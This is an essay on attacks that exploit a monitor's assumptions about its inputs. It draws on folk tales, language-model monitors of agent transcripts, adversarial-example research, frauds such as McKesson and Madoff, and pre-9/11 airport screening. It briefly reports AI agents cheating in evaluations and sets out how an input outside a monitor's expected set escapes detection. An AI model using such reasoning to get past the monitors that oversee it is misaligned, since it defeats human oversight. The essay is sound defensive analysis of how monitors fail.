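# Attacks that exploit a monitor's assumptions about what inputs it will see

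## What a monitor assumes and how an input can fall outside it

A monitor is a person, rule or program that examines inputs or actions and decides whether to block, flag or allow each one. Auditors, airport screeners, spam filters and network intrusion detectors are monitors, as are the language models that some organisations now use to check the work of AI systems. Whoever designs a monitor has a set of expected inputs in mind, even if nobody wrote it down. An attacker can get past the monitor by sending something outside that set, without hiding anything from its existing checks.

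A widely told folk tale illustrates this kind of failure. In the version that the fact-checking site Snopes collected in 1998, a factory worker steals wheelbarrows for twenty years by pushing one full of straw up to the gate every night. The guard looks through the straw, finds nothing and lets him go. On the worker's last day, the guard begs to know what he has been stealing, and the worker tells him. In *The Exploits of the Incomparable Mulla Nasrudin* (1983), a collection about the trickster of Middle Eastern folklore, Nasrudin smuggles donkeys from Persia to Greece loaded with panniers of straw. Shackle (2024), in *A fabulously transformative journey*, heard the Nasrudin version among tales told from the Balkans to China, and heard it from her Portuguese great-grandmother with a merchant named Pedro in his place. On the Irish border, according to Leary (2018), in *Bicycles, 'Barrows,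 and Donkeys*, the traveller has a bicycle or a wheelbarrow and a load of hay, turf or potatoes, which carried no customs duty.

The guards in these stories are suspicious and try hard to catch the smuggler. Nasrudin even tells them that he is one. In a 1952 joke book that Snopes quotes, the guard has the straw analysed for special chemical properties. But he assumes the barrow is only there to carry goods, so further tests on the straw can't help him.

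### Agents, transcripts and the monitors that read them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The transcript is the record of the agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and results. Transcripts are long and numerous, so people increasingly use software to read them. For example, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built an AI tool to search its past evaluation transcripts for cheating.

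A language-model monitor is a second language model that receives all or part of a transcript, along with written instructions on what to look for, and returns a label. For example, the monitor in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reads all of an agent's reasoning and actions, in order, during a hacking exercise, then labels both the whole run and individual actions within it.

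A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated its misses by running it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. It rightly treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Another reason to do so is that these cases include only forms of cheating that people knew how to recognise.

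### The chain of assumptions

A monitor's designers decide what to collect, how to represent it, how much of it to judge at one time (the unit of analysis), which categories each piece can fall into, and what happens after the verdict. Each decision rests on an assumption about what inputs the monitor will see.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of these decisions with a worked example. Models had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises, and the researchers wanted to know whether the test was at fault. They began by collecting transcripts and discarding the empty and incomplete runs. This is sensible for a quality check, but it assumes that whatever matters happens in runs that finish. In a security monitor, the same filter would discard a run in which the agent did some damage and then crashed.

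Researchers reading a sample of low-scoring runs found agents that had declined to go on, often because a step was "too dangerous". They then wrote a small program to search the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals that contained none of the obvious words, and the phrasing varied from one generation of models to the next. The program relied on refusals sharing a vocabulary, and that assumption failed because of ordinary variation in wording, with no adversary involved.

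Dubois and colleagues had to decide how much text the replacement, a language-model monitor, should judge at once. They considered stopping at the first sign of refusal but decided against it, because a model may refuse at first and comply later, which only the whole transcript shows. Judging more text at once has a drawback, since language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. The border guards faced the same choice without knowing it. If they judged each of Nasrudin's crossings separately, they saw only a man with some straw, but a guard who compared the two would have noticed that he rode out on a donkey and walked back without it, and could have worked out that he was smuggling donkeys.

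The new monitor sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without declining it) and critical refusal (it never makes an attempt). Dubois and colleagues advise that it can help to add an "other" category for transcripts that fit none of the listed ones. Without it, the monitor has to assign every transcript to a category somebody has already named. This is the closed-world assumption, and detectors trained on labelled examples often have it built in.

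The last decision, what to do after a verdict, also carries an assumption, which two men exploit in another story from the Snopes collection. They buy a park bench, keep the receipt and carry the bench around Central Park. Police officers stop them, read the receipt and let them go. After several weeks, every officer in the park knows that the men own the bench they are carrying, and the men start stealing benches, eventually taking several dozen. Collection, representation and categories were all adequate on the first day, but the police responded to false alarms by no longer checking, and the men took advantage of that.

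### Evasion and unanticipated input

Evasion means disguising an input of a known harmful kind so that the check meant for it fails. An unanticipated input lies outside the expected set, and the monitor has no suitable check for it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the existing check would catch the input if it worked perfectly. Email spammers used to misspell words that would have identified their messages as spam. This was evasion, because a filter that recognised every misspelling would have caught them, and researchers did build one that coped with the trick. The wheelbarrow was an unanticipated input, because even a perfect search of the straw would have let it through.

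The test gives a clear answer only when the expected inputs are clearly described, and often they are not. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of image spam, in which a spammer composes a picture from scratch to get an advertisement past automatic detection and attaches it to an email. The same email can be classified in two ways, depending on how the filter's designers would describe the inputs they expect. If they would say "mail, some of which is unwanted advertising", image spam is a known harmful kind in disguise, so it counts as evasion. If they would say "messages that consist of text", the picture falls outside the set, because even a filter that reads text flawlessly finds no text to read.

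The two descriptions suggest different repairs. Engineers who treat the attack as evasion will tune the text filter, whereas treating it as an unanticipated input would lead them to notice that nothing in their system examines images. A broad description also makes a monitor seem able to check more than it can. If the guards' expected inputs are described as "contraband", they include donkeys, and Nasrudin counts as having evaded a check even though the guards had no check that a donkey could fail. It seems safer to describe the expected inputs by what the checks can examine than by what the monitor's owner hoped to stop.

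### How much freedom the attacker has

The image-spam example comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that papers proposing defences against adversarial examples seldom gave a realistic threat model. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err, and a threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state whether the attacker needs one particular error or any error, whether the attacker knows the model's internals or only sees its answers to queries, who moves first, and whether the game repeats. A threat model can fail because it is wrong on a single point, as aviation security before September 2001 was wrong about what hijackers wanted.

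Most of their attention went to what the attacker may submit. They distinguished five degrees of freedom, from the tightest to the loosest.

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given example, with changes that no human could detect | No compelling real case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given example, with any changes that leave its content intact | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped or re-filmed from a television screen |
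| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a human | A disguise that gets a banned person past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks the face recognition on a stolen phone |

Nasrudin had to deliver a donkey and could otherwise do as he liked, which makes him a content-constrained attacker.

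Research at the time fell near the top of the table. In the standard set-up, the attacker receives an image x with correct label y and adds a change δ, chosen to maximise the model's error measure L(x + δ, y) while keeping the size of δ under a fixed limit ε. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that followed these rules, many of them citing security as the reason, but could not find one real product or service whose attacker needed the change to be undetectable. The most common motivating example was someone subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car would misread it. That attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow down in the wind.

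Gilmer and colleagues backed the argument with a small experiment. The best defence then available for a standard collection of handwritten digits had withstood every attack that kept within its size limit. They dropped the limit and altered only the background pixels, leaving each digit perfectly legible, and the defence's robustness fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no access to the model's internals or training data. The model made a mistake after a median of six attempts.

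Small changes may never have been meant to represent real attackers. Ian Goodfellow, who helped start this line of research and co-wrote the 2018 paper, had proposed them as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. He added a note to the paper defending such work as basic research that might later be relevant to security. His hope was reasonable, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to be carrying over.

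The field has since moved to the opposite extreme. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt whether research on attacking and defending language models is making any progress, and note that it almost always lets the attacker submit any input. They regard resistance to small changes as a necessary test of robustness but not a sufficient one. Their concern is the opposite of the one raised in 2018. The more realistic setting has made robustness harder to measure, because with no limit on the attacker there is no agreed standard for comparing defences. Automated search, which had reliably found the worst inputs for image classifiers, was also doing less well against language models than people working by hand.

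### Average detection and the worst case

Suppose that a monitor's designers have listed ten kinds of attack, and that the monitor catches 99% of each but only 2% of an eleventh kind that nobody listed. A test that covers only the listed kinds gives a detection rate of 99%. If one in a thousand test attacks were of the eleventh kind, the rate would still be 98.9%. But an attacker who knows about the eleventh kind and can choose which attack to use will use only that one, and will succeed 98% of the time. The attacker will also be flagged far less often. If attempts are independent, someone using a listed kind can expect about 99 flags before the first success, while someone using the eleventh kind can expect about one flag for every 49 successes.

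A monitor's average miss rate on a test limits its miss rate on one kind of attack only if that kind makes up a large enough share of the test. Let m be the share of all test attacks that the monitor misses, and let w be the share of test attacks that belong to that kind. The misses on that kind cannot outnumber all the misses, so its miss rate is at most m/w. If m is 1% and the test contains ten equally common kinds, the monitor misses at most 10% of the attacks of any one kind. If m is still 1% but a kind makes up only 1% of the test, the monitor could miss every attack of that kind. If a kind is not in the test, w is zero, and the average sets no limit on its miss rate, however low the average is.

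Scores that sound like worst-case guarantees can be averages too. In the 2018 literature, the usual measure of "adversarial robustness" was performance under the worst small change to each image, averaged over images drawn at random. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead submit unaltered images until the model got one wrong. They called this the test set attack, and several published defences had made it easier by raising the model's error rate on ordinary images. In 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that there might be progress against average-case vulnerabilities in language models but that worst-case security had barely improved.

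A monitor's average performance is still useful to know, because many attackers are unsophisticated and reuse known attacks. Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors knowing that a determined attacker could fool them. How much weight to put on the average depends on which attackers the monitor faces. In one comparison that they reproduce, a hardened image classifier made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one, and was worth using only if attackers using the specified method would be present at least 7.1% of the time. It also depends on what happens after a detection. If a social network bans an account the first time it catches a prohibited upload, an attacker has few chances to search for a kind of upload that the monitor misses, but the ban does little against an attacker who already knows one.

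## Frauds that target what auditors take for granted

Company fraud provides some of the best-documented examples of attackers who knew what a monitor did not check. Large frauds tend to end in a trial or an official inquiry, so there is usually a record of what the auditors examined and what the fraudster showed them. An auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its financial position. Bank officials, warehouse inspectors and government examiners do similar work, and fraudsters have deceived them too.

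### Genuine banknotes on forged authority

In late 1924 Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese businessman, forged a contract in which the Bank of Portugal appeared to authorise a private syndicate to order banknotes for Angola, then a Portuguese colony. His associates took it to Waterlow & Sons, the London firm that printed the Bank's 500-escudo notes, and said the order had to stay secret. Waterlow accepted the letters of authority they brought and delivered hundreds of thousands of notes during 1925. Reis used the money to found a bank and start buying shares in the Bank of Portugal.

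Officials looking for counterfeits examine the paper, engraving and ink. This works as long as counterfeiters have to imitate the official printer, but Reis had hired the official printer. When rumours of false 500-escudo notes spread in 1925, the Bank's experts examined some and found nothing wrong with them, and better tests of the printing would not have helped.

In December 1925, after a Lisbon newspaper had raised questions about his bank, officials in Porto exposed him by checking serial numbers and finding pairs of notes that shared one. Waterlow had reused numbers from a legitimate order. The Bank withdrew the whole issue, and the dispute over who should bear the loss went through the English courts for years, until the House of Lords held Waterlow liable to the Bank in 1932. As far as the usual histories show, the case led to no new rule on examining banknotes, but the ruling gave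 printers a strong reason to confirm orders directly with the central bank.

### McKesson & Robbins and its foreign drug trade

McKesson & Robbins was a large American drug wholesaler. Its president, known as F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. He and three of his brothers, all using false names, invented a foreign trade in crude drugs. Two of the brothers held senior jobs at the company and the third was outside it. At the end of 1937 the company reported $44.3 million of inventory and $25.8 million owed by customers. According to a summary that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members during hearings at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, about $10 million of the inventory and $9 million of the customer debts did not exist.

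Price Waterhouse's auditors spent 21,000 hours on that year's audit. They compared the stock sheets with the company's running inventory, checked the arithmetic, and compared prices with purchase invoices and trade journals. They also traced charges and payments through customers' accounts. Musica's group had supplied forged purchase orders, invoices and shipping notices, along with monthly statements from a sham finance house in Canada, and the papers were consistent with one another. Time's *ACCOUNTING* reports that a Price Waterhouse man called the fictitious department "the best-run department in the business" when the story broke.

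The auditors did not count the drugs or write to the customers. As Baxter (1999) explains in *McKesson & Robbins*, Price Waterhouse had agreed to leave out both steps when it took on the audit in 1924. The auditors discussed writing to customers with the president, who asked them not to. They thought it unnecessary anyway, because the foreign accounts looked excellent, large payments kept coming in, and a sales agent had guaranteed the debts against losses of up to $900,000. The guarantee covered about a tenth of the fictitious total, and the agent was a sham too.

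The auditors did check the stock with companies outside McKesson. From 1935, five Canadian suppliers were supposedly holding the drugs until McKesson sold them, and each year these suppliers mailed letters to the auditors' offices confirming the quantities. But the conspirators also ran the suppliers, which the auditors had taken for granted existed as independent businesses. During the hearings, SEC lawyers asked whether auditors should verify this, which suggests that doing so was not yet an agreed part of an audit.

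The fraud came out in 1938, when the company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, looked into the drug trade and found that the credit reports on the sales agent were forgeries. The profession changed its rules within a year. *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (American Institute of Accountants, 1948) reprints the new requirements that auditors attend the stocktaking and write to debtors directly, wherever practicable and reasonable. Some auditors had already been doing both, usually by special arrangement with the client.

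These rules would have made Musica's fraud harder, since somebody would have had to reply to auditors on behalf of more than 700 customer accounts. They were weaker on the drugs in Canada. Auditors could still accept an outside custodian's written confirmation that it held the goods. They had to make "supplementary inquiries" only if the goods were a significant share of the company's assets. McKesson's goods would have met that test, but the rule let the auditor decide what to ask.

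The Institute also warned that auditors could rule out fraud only by examining every transaction, which would be prohibitively expensive. This is true of many frauds, but at McKesson, examining every transaction would mostly have meant reading more forged invoices, and visiting one of the suppliers would have cost much less.

### Looking at the goods: the salad oil tanks

Attending a stocktaking helps only if the auditor can tell what is there. Tino De Angelis, who ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil in Bayonne, New Jersey, borrowed heavily against soybean oil in storage tanks. A warehousing subsidiary of American Express took charge of the tanks and issued receipts stating how much oil they held. Lenders advanced money on the receipts because they trusted American Express's name, while American Express relied on inspectors who lowered a weight through a hatch in the top of each tank.

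The inspectors assumed that whatever lay under the hatch filled the rest of the tank. Fortune (2024) reports that in June 1960 a man who said he worked the night shift telephoned the head of the subsidiary and told him that the inspectors' weight dropped into a metal chamber full of soybean oil, while the rest of the tank held water. A surprise inspection found every opening welded shut except the measuring hatch, and then found water in five tanks. American Express still stayed in business with De Angelis for three more years. De Angelis also stole blank receipts and forged his own, according to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*, so some receipts covered oil that was not in any tank.

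De Angelis had bet on rising prices in the futures market. Soybean prices fell, his company went bankrupt in November 1963, and the receivers who came to collect its assets discovered the fraud. In 1966 the accounting profession issued guidance on public warehouses. Its codified text, PCAOB (1972), covers the warehouse's controls, the work of the warehouse's auditor, and what the auditor of the goods' owner should do. This was a useful addition to the 1939 rules, which accepted a custodian's letter but said little about how the custodian knew what it held.

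### Wirecard and the missing cash

Auditors had traditionally checked cash more carefully than inventory. In January 1939 an accountant in Georgia complained to the American Institute of Accountants (1939) that the profession put great effort into verifying perhaps $3 million of cash and, in some instances, practically none into verifying $40 million of inventory. Even so, Wirecard, a German payments company, was later able to report cash that did not exist.

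Wirecard reported large profits from payments that partner firms, mainly in Asia and Dubai, supposedly processed on its behalf. By the end of 2019, about €1.9 billion of the proceeds was supposed to be in escrow accounts, held by a trustee for Wirecard. For several years, its auditor, EY, had reportedly accepted confirmations from the trustee and documents from Wirecard without getting confirmation from the bank. EY assumed the trustee was independent of Wirecard and had access to a real account. Price Waterhouse had made much the same assumptions about the Canadian suppliers.

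The money in Wirecard's 2019 accounts was supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said the documents showing the balances were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. EY refused to approve the accounts, and Wirecard conceded the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. A 2021 German law required listed companies to change auditors after ten years, raised auditors' liability, and gave the financial regulator more power to investigate accounts. It dealt mainly with auditors' incentives and independence, and less with what evidence they could accept.

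### Madoff and the trades that examiners never confirmed

Bernard Madoff ran a respected stock-trading firm in New York. He also managed money for investors and sent them statements of trades he had not made. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC received six substantive complaints about him between 1992 and 2008, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). Kotz, who was the SEC's Inspector General, found that its staff had carried out three examinations and two investigations without once verifying the trading through an independent party.

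The examinations of 2004 and 2005 looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker learns that a customer is about to place a large order and trades first, to profit when the order moves the price. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) points out that front-running would have explained Madoff's steady returns. The suspicion was serious, but front-running requires real trades, so the examiners were looking for a crime that Madoff could have committed only if his statements were largely true.

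Consultants working for the Inspector General later ran the missing check on a sample of 14 large American shares. For 26 January 2005, Madoff's confirmations to a single client fund showed holdings of 35,682,300 of these shares. The Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of brokers' shareholdings, had recorded 90,200 in his firm's account, and most of those probably belonged to its legitimate trading business. The consultants also found that another client's statements showed trades in 1,643,600 Oracle shares on one day in March 2005, about 12 times the volume that the whole firm had reported to the market that day.

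SEC staff had come close to this check several times. In 1992 they obtained depository records, but they got them from Madoff. In the 2004 examination they drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data but never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review. In 2005 an official asked a bank about Madoff's recent activity because Madoff had said he cleared trades through it, and the bank replied that there was none. Examiners on the case testified that they never saw the reply.

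Madoff had prepared for closer scrutiny than he got. The SEC (2009) alleged that two of his programmers generated thousands of pages of false records, including imitation depository reports, and a jury convicted both men in 2014. According to the Justice Department, their programs also changed account holders' names to help explain why the SEC would not find clients' shares at the depository. An examiner who asked Madoff for depository records could therefore have received convincing fakes. Madoff later said he was "astonished" that the SEC did not follow up with the depository, according to the official summary in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

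Madoff confessed in December 2008, when investors wanted more money back than he had. By then the failed examinations had also done harm, because he had cited them to reassure hesitant investors. In response to his and other frauds, the SEC (2010) adopted rules that require many advisers who control clients' assets to undergo an annual surprise examination by an independent accountant. The firm holding the assets must also send statements directly to clients. Previously an adviser could send the statements itself if it underwent an annual surprise examination.

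### Possibilities never considered and possibilities dismissed

These checkers tested the quality of a record or a banknote. They assumed that the thing recorded was real, or that someone with authority had issued the note. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes and petty theft, which tend to leave gaps and contradictions in the books. It works badly against somebody who invents a business, because an invented business is easier to document neatly than a real one. McKesson's fictitious foreign drug trade had no bad debts and gave no allowances to dissatisfied customers. Auditors who assumed the trade was real saw this as good management, when it might have made them wonder whether the customers existed.

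But the checkers may deserve more blame than this account implies. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, submitted versions of a complaint about Madoff to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and described a Ponzi scheme as "highly likely". Testimony released by the SEC shows that at least one official who knew of his report also knew that the earlier examinations had focused on front-running.

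So the SEC as an institution had considered the possibility and dismissed it. Kotz found that the staff who received the 2005 complaint expressed disbelief almost immediately, then spent most of their investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. He told senators that many people "just didn't believe" Madoff could be running such a scheme (The Washington Times, 2009). Staff also missed the fraud for more mundane reasons. A supervisor said theyrather focused on front-running because "that was the area of expertise for my crew", as quoted by the law firm Cooley. One team feared legal liability if it contacted Madoff's client funds, and managers moved the other team to a different project before it had finished. Kotz found no evidence that bribery or personal connections had influenced the work.

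Some of the people who checked on Madoff may not have considered that he might be committing fraud. An organisation can hold a warning that the people designing its checks don't know about. Members of the SEC's 2004 team said that they had not seen the hedge fund manager's complaint that helped prompt their examination, or all of its supporting documents. In 1992 the SEC suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure that the associate's customers got their money back. Kotz thought that the staff seemed not to have considered that Madoff might be repaying those customers with other clients' money.

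Hindsight makes these cases hard to judge. After a scandal, the people responsible have a motive to call the fraud unimaginable, while critics who know the answer find the warnings clearer than they were. The safest evidence is what people wrote or did before the fraud was exposed, such as Markopolos's complaints, the 1960 tip about the oil tanks and Price Waterhouse's 1924 agreement. It is less certain that checking with outsiders would have settled the Madoff case. The consultants used real trading data, but Madoff had told examiners that he traded in Europe, and the consultants could not verify his options trading. They concluded that the discrepancies would probably have exposed the fraud if examiners had inquired further.

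By this standard, Alves Reis's fraud holds up best against the objection. The Bank's experts took the rumours seriously and examined the notes, but seem not to have considered that its own printer might have made them for somebody else. McKesson holds up in part. Auditors knew that stock and debts could be overstated and how to check them, but left out those steps because of cost and the client's wishes. They do not appear to have expected an entire set of sham suppliers, agents and bankers. The salad oil case holds up only until June 1960, when the tipster described the trick and inspectors found water. Wirecard mostly does not hold up, since journalists and investors who had bet against the shares had been alleging false accounts for years, and in 2019 the German regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

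The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. If nobody has thought of a possibility, somebody has to find it or the check has to be broad enough to catch it anyway. If somebody has thought of it but found it unbelievable, a longer list of possible frauds will not help much. Routine confirmation with an independent party would help more, because it would happen whether or not the examiner believed the allegation. The Inspector General's consultants made a narrower recommendation, that examiners verify a sample of trades or balances with outside bodies whenever an examination involved specific allegations of fraud.

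### Which audit evidence is now cheap to forge

The older frauds needed accomplices, who cost money and could talk. A brother helped Musica keep the sham companies going. Madoff's programmers, according to the SEC, eventually refused to produce more false records, then demanded a pay rise of nearly 25% and bonuses of more than $60,000 each. Generative AI can now do some of this work. *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, a 2026 report that the Internal Audit Foundation produced with the audit-software company AuditBoard, reproduces a café receipt and an office-supplies invoice that ChatGPT made from two-sentence prompts. The receipt looks like a photocopy and shows the date and total given in the prompt.

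Both documents look plausible at first glance but have small faults, such as overlapping formatting, arithmetic errors and misplaced logos or barcodes. The Foundation suggests that auditors learn to recognise them. That seems worthwhile while forgeries still contain such faults, but it is another test of a record's quality, and it will catch fewer forgeries as the tools improve.

In late 2025 the Foundation and AuditBoard surveyed 373 senior internal auditors, who check controls within their own organisations. Of these, 65% were worried about fabricated invoices or financial documents, and 62% said their teams were unprepared or minimally prepared to detect AI-enabled fraud. These figures measure opinion, and AuditBoard, which sells audit software, has an interest in the result because the most common complaint was a lack of suitable tools. Only 18% knew of an attempt against their own organisation,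 though another 34% were unsure. Those who described incidents mentioned false identity documents and selfies, withdrawal requests that looked AI-generated, "deep-fake" calls to a call centre, and an attempt to set up fictitious suppliers.

The Foundation also describes a hypothetical fraud in which a language model analyzes a company's payment records, invents a supplier and its invoices, and then answers the accounts department's questions. Forging a document has long been possible, but running a fake supplier that replies promptly and refers to real past transactions used to take a person's time. An auditor who checks an invoice by calling the number printed on it, or by emailing the supplier, should now give the reply less weight. Scanned bank letters and screenshots of account balances should also carry less weight, especially when they come through the company under audit.

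Evidence that never passes through the fraudster's hands has not become easier to fake in the same way. A better image generator does not change the number of shares on the depository's books, the amount of oil in a tank, or what a bank tells an auditor who contacts it at an address found independently. In *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, McKenzie, who used to work at the payments company Stripe, describes a case in Minnesota that turned on such evidence. The state pays daycare centres to look after children, and its investigators said they had repeatedly visited centres and filmed them with no children inside, at times when the paperwork named particular children as present. The investigators believed more than half of the payments were fraudulent, though other officials would not accept a figure that went beyond criminal convictions. McKenzie notes that frauds of this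 sort can be clumsy, with one person filling in dozens of adjacent rows on a sign-in sheet. A language model could help produce a more convincing sheet, but investigators who visited would still find no children.

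## Security screening built around the wrong attacker

Before September 2001, US airline security officials worried mainly about bombers who put a suitcase on a plane and stayed on the ground, and about hijackers who took hostages to bargain. The 19 men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September intended to crash them and die. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, found serious flaws in every layer of security relevant to hijacking, and no layer had kept any of the hijackers off a plane.

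### Ten hijackers selected for extra scrutiny

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to use the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS). It scored passengers' profiles, marked those who might be a threat as "selectees", and added a few others at random. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*, CAPPS selected 10 of the 19 hijackers, including 9 of the 10 on the two American Airlines flights.

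The scoring probably picked out seven of the selected hijackers. Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, was apparently a random choice. *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes how an airline agent at Washington's Dulles airport selected two brothers himself, because one had no photo identification and both seemed suspicious. Judging CAPPS also requires knowing how many harmless passengers it selected, since marking half of all travellers at random would have done about as well. Still, the system had marked more than half of the attackers for a closer look by the time they boarded.

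The airline had to scan a selectee's checked bags for explosives or keep them off the plane until the selectee had boarded. Nobody had to search the selectee or the selectee's hand luggage. The airline held Atta's bags until he was on board. The 9/11 Commission's staff paper *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* names four selectees who had checked no bags, so their selection had no consequences.

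Holding a bag until its owner boards is a sensible precaution against a bomber who does not plan to fly. The last major attack on a US airliner had been the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, which used an unaccompanied suitcase. But a passenger who intends to die on the flight passes the check by boarding.

Airlines had once searched selectees' hand luggage too. The FAA dropped this requirement when it computerised the system in 1997, mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays, though officials also believed the main threat was a bomber who wanted to survive. The Commission heard that officials also limited the consequences of selection because they thought the checkpoints were working. Government auditors had been reporting serious weaknesses at those checkpoints for twenty years.

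CAPPS selected about half of the hijackers, but the response stopped none of them. A better profile would not have helped, because even if CAPPS had selected all 19, the airlines would only have scanned or delayed a few more suitcases, and the men would still have boarded.

### Permitted knives and cooperative crews

Every hijacker also had to pass through a checkpoint metal detector set to respond to about as much metal as a small handgun contains. The airlines' guide for screeners, which the FAA had helped develop, explicitly allowed knives with blades under four inches. The FAA did not consider such knives menacing, and most local laws permitted them. In 1993 the agency had rejected a proposal to ban all knives, because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have made the queues worse.

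Cameras at Dulles recorded the screening of the five men who hijacked American flight 77. Two of them set off two metal detectors each. A screener checked them with a hand-held detector and let them through without finding out what had caused the alarms. An expert who reviewed the video for the Commission called the screener's work "marginal at best". But a more careful screener might have made no difference. The Commission's staff thought that several hijackers were probably carrying utility knives or pocket knives that the guidelines permitted, so a screener who found one would have handed it back.

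Some of the weapons may have been prohibited. People on two of the flights reported Mace, an irritant spray, and a passenger on flight 77 reported box cutters. The guide banned box cutters from the cabin but did not explain how to tell them from pocket utility knives, and carrying Mace required the airline's express permission. If the hijackers carried these items through the checkpoints, that was an ordinary detection failure, because screeners missed things they were supposed to find.

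A small knife seemed tolerable partly because the FAA's "Common Strategy" taught crews to accommodate hijackers' demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. The strategy drew on scores of hijackings since the 1960s, in which the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. Jane Garvey, who headed the FAA in 2001, described the 1985 hijacking of TWA flight 847 as a watershed for US aviation security. The hijackers moved the plane from place to place and eventually took the hostages off in Beirut.

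The same strategy made cockpit doors nearly irrelevant. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 4* notes that an intruder could have forced the doors then in use, that keys were widely available, and that crews could let people in under certain circumstances. In early 2001, the head of the pilots' union's security committee responded to a proposal for stronger doors by saying he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

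The FAA described its system as layered, with each layer backed up by others if it failed. This works well when the layers fail for different reasons. The treatment of selectees, the knife rules and the instructions to crews all depended on the belief that an attacker would want to survive, so they all failed on the same morning because that belief was false. Passengers on the fourth plane, United flight 93, learned by telephone that other hijacked planes had hit the World Trade Center. They abandoned the old advice and fought the hijackers, who crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field short of its target.

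### Suicide hijacking was already on file

According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the FAA's intelligence analysts wrote a paper in August 1999 on how Osama bin Ladin's network might hijack a plane, and one of their scenarios was a "suicide hijacking operation". They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric imprisoned in the United States. They assumed that hijackers want to bargain, so they dismissed the one scenario that left no room for bargaining. In 2000 and early 2001 the FAA told airlines and airports that it had no indication of any group "currently thinking in that direction".

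Military planners had also considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

These aviation officials had a better excuse than the SEC staff who dismissed Markopolos's complaint about Madoff, because the FAA had no credible, specific intelligence of a plot to use airliners as weapons in the United States. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of reported threats.

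The Commission thought a serious review of the scenario could still have led the FAA to search CAPPS selectees, strengthen cockpit doors and prepare crews for a different kind of hijacker. It wanted the government to make imagining such scenarios routine.

### The rules added after each plot

The Commission's staff observed that most features of the aviation security system had developed in response to specific incidents. This remained true after 2001.

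| Date | Attack or plot | Gap in the existing checks | Main changes in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Hijackers who meant to die | Small blades allowed, crews told to cooperate | Knives banned from cabins, reinforced cockpit doors, federal screeners, more air marshals |
| December 2001 | Explosives in a passenger's shoes | Screeners did not routinely examine shoes | Shoe checks for some passengers, then for everyone from August 2006 |
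| August 2006 | Liquid explosives for flights from London | Passengers could carry drinks and other liquids | A ban on most liquids, soon relaxed to allow small containers |
| December 2009 | Explosives in a passenger's underwear | Metal detectors respond only to metal | Much wider use of body scanners |
| October 2010 | Bombs in printers sent as air freight | Cargo received less scrutiny than passengers | Limits on toner cartridges and on cargo from Yemen, closer screening of high-risk freight |

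Routine screening stopped none of the last four. Passengers and crew overpowered the shoe bomber, Richard Reid, and the 2009 bomber, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, after their devices failed to go off properly. British police had the 2006 plotters under surveillance, and Saudi intelligence warned of the parcels in 2010. Police in England searched one of those parcels and initially found nothing.

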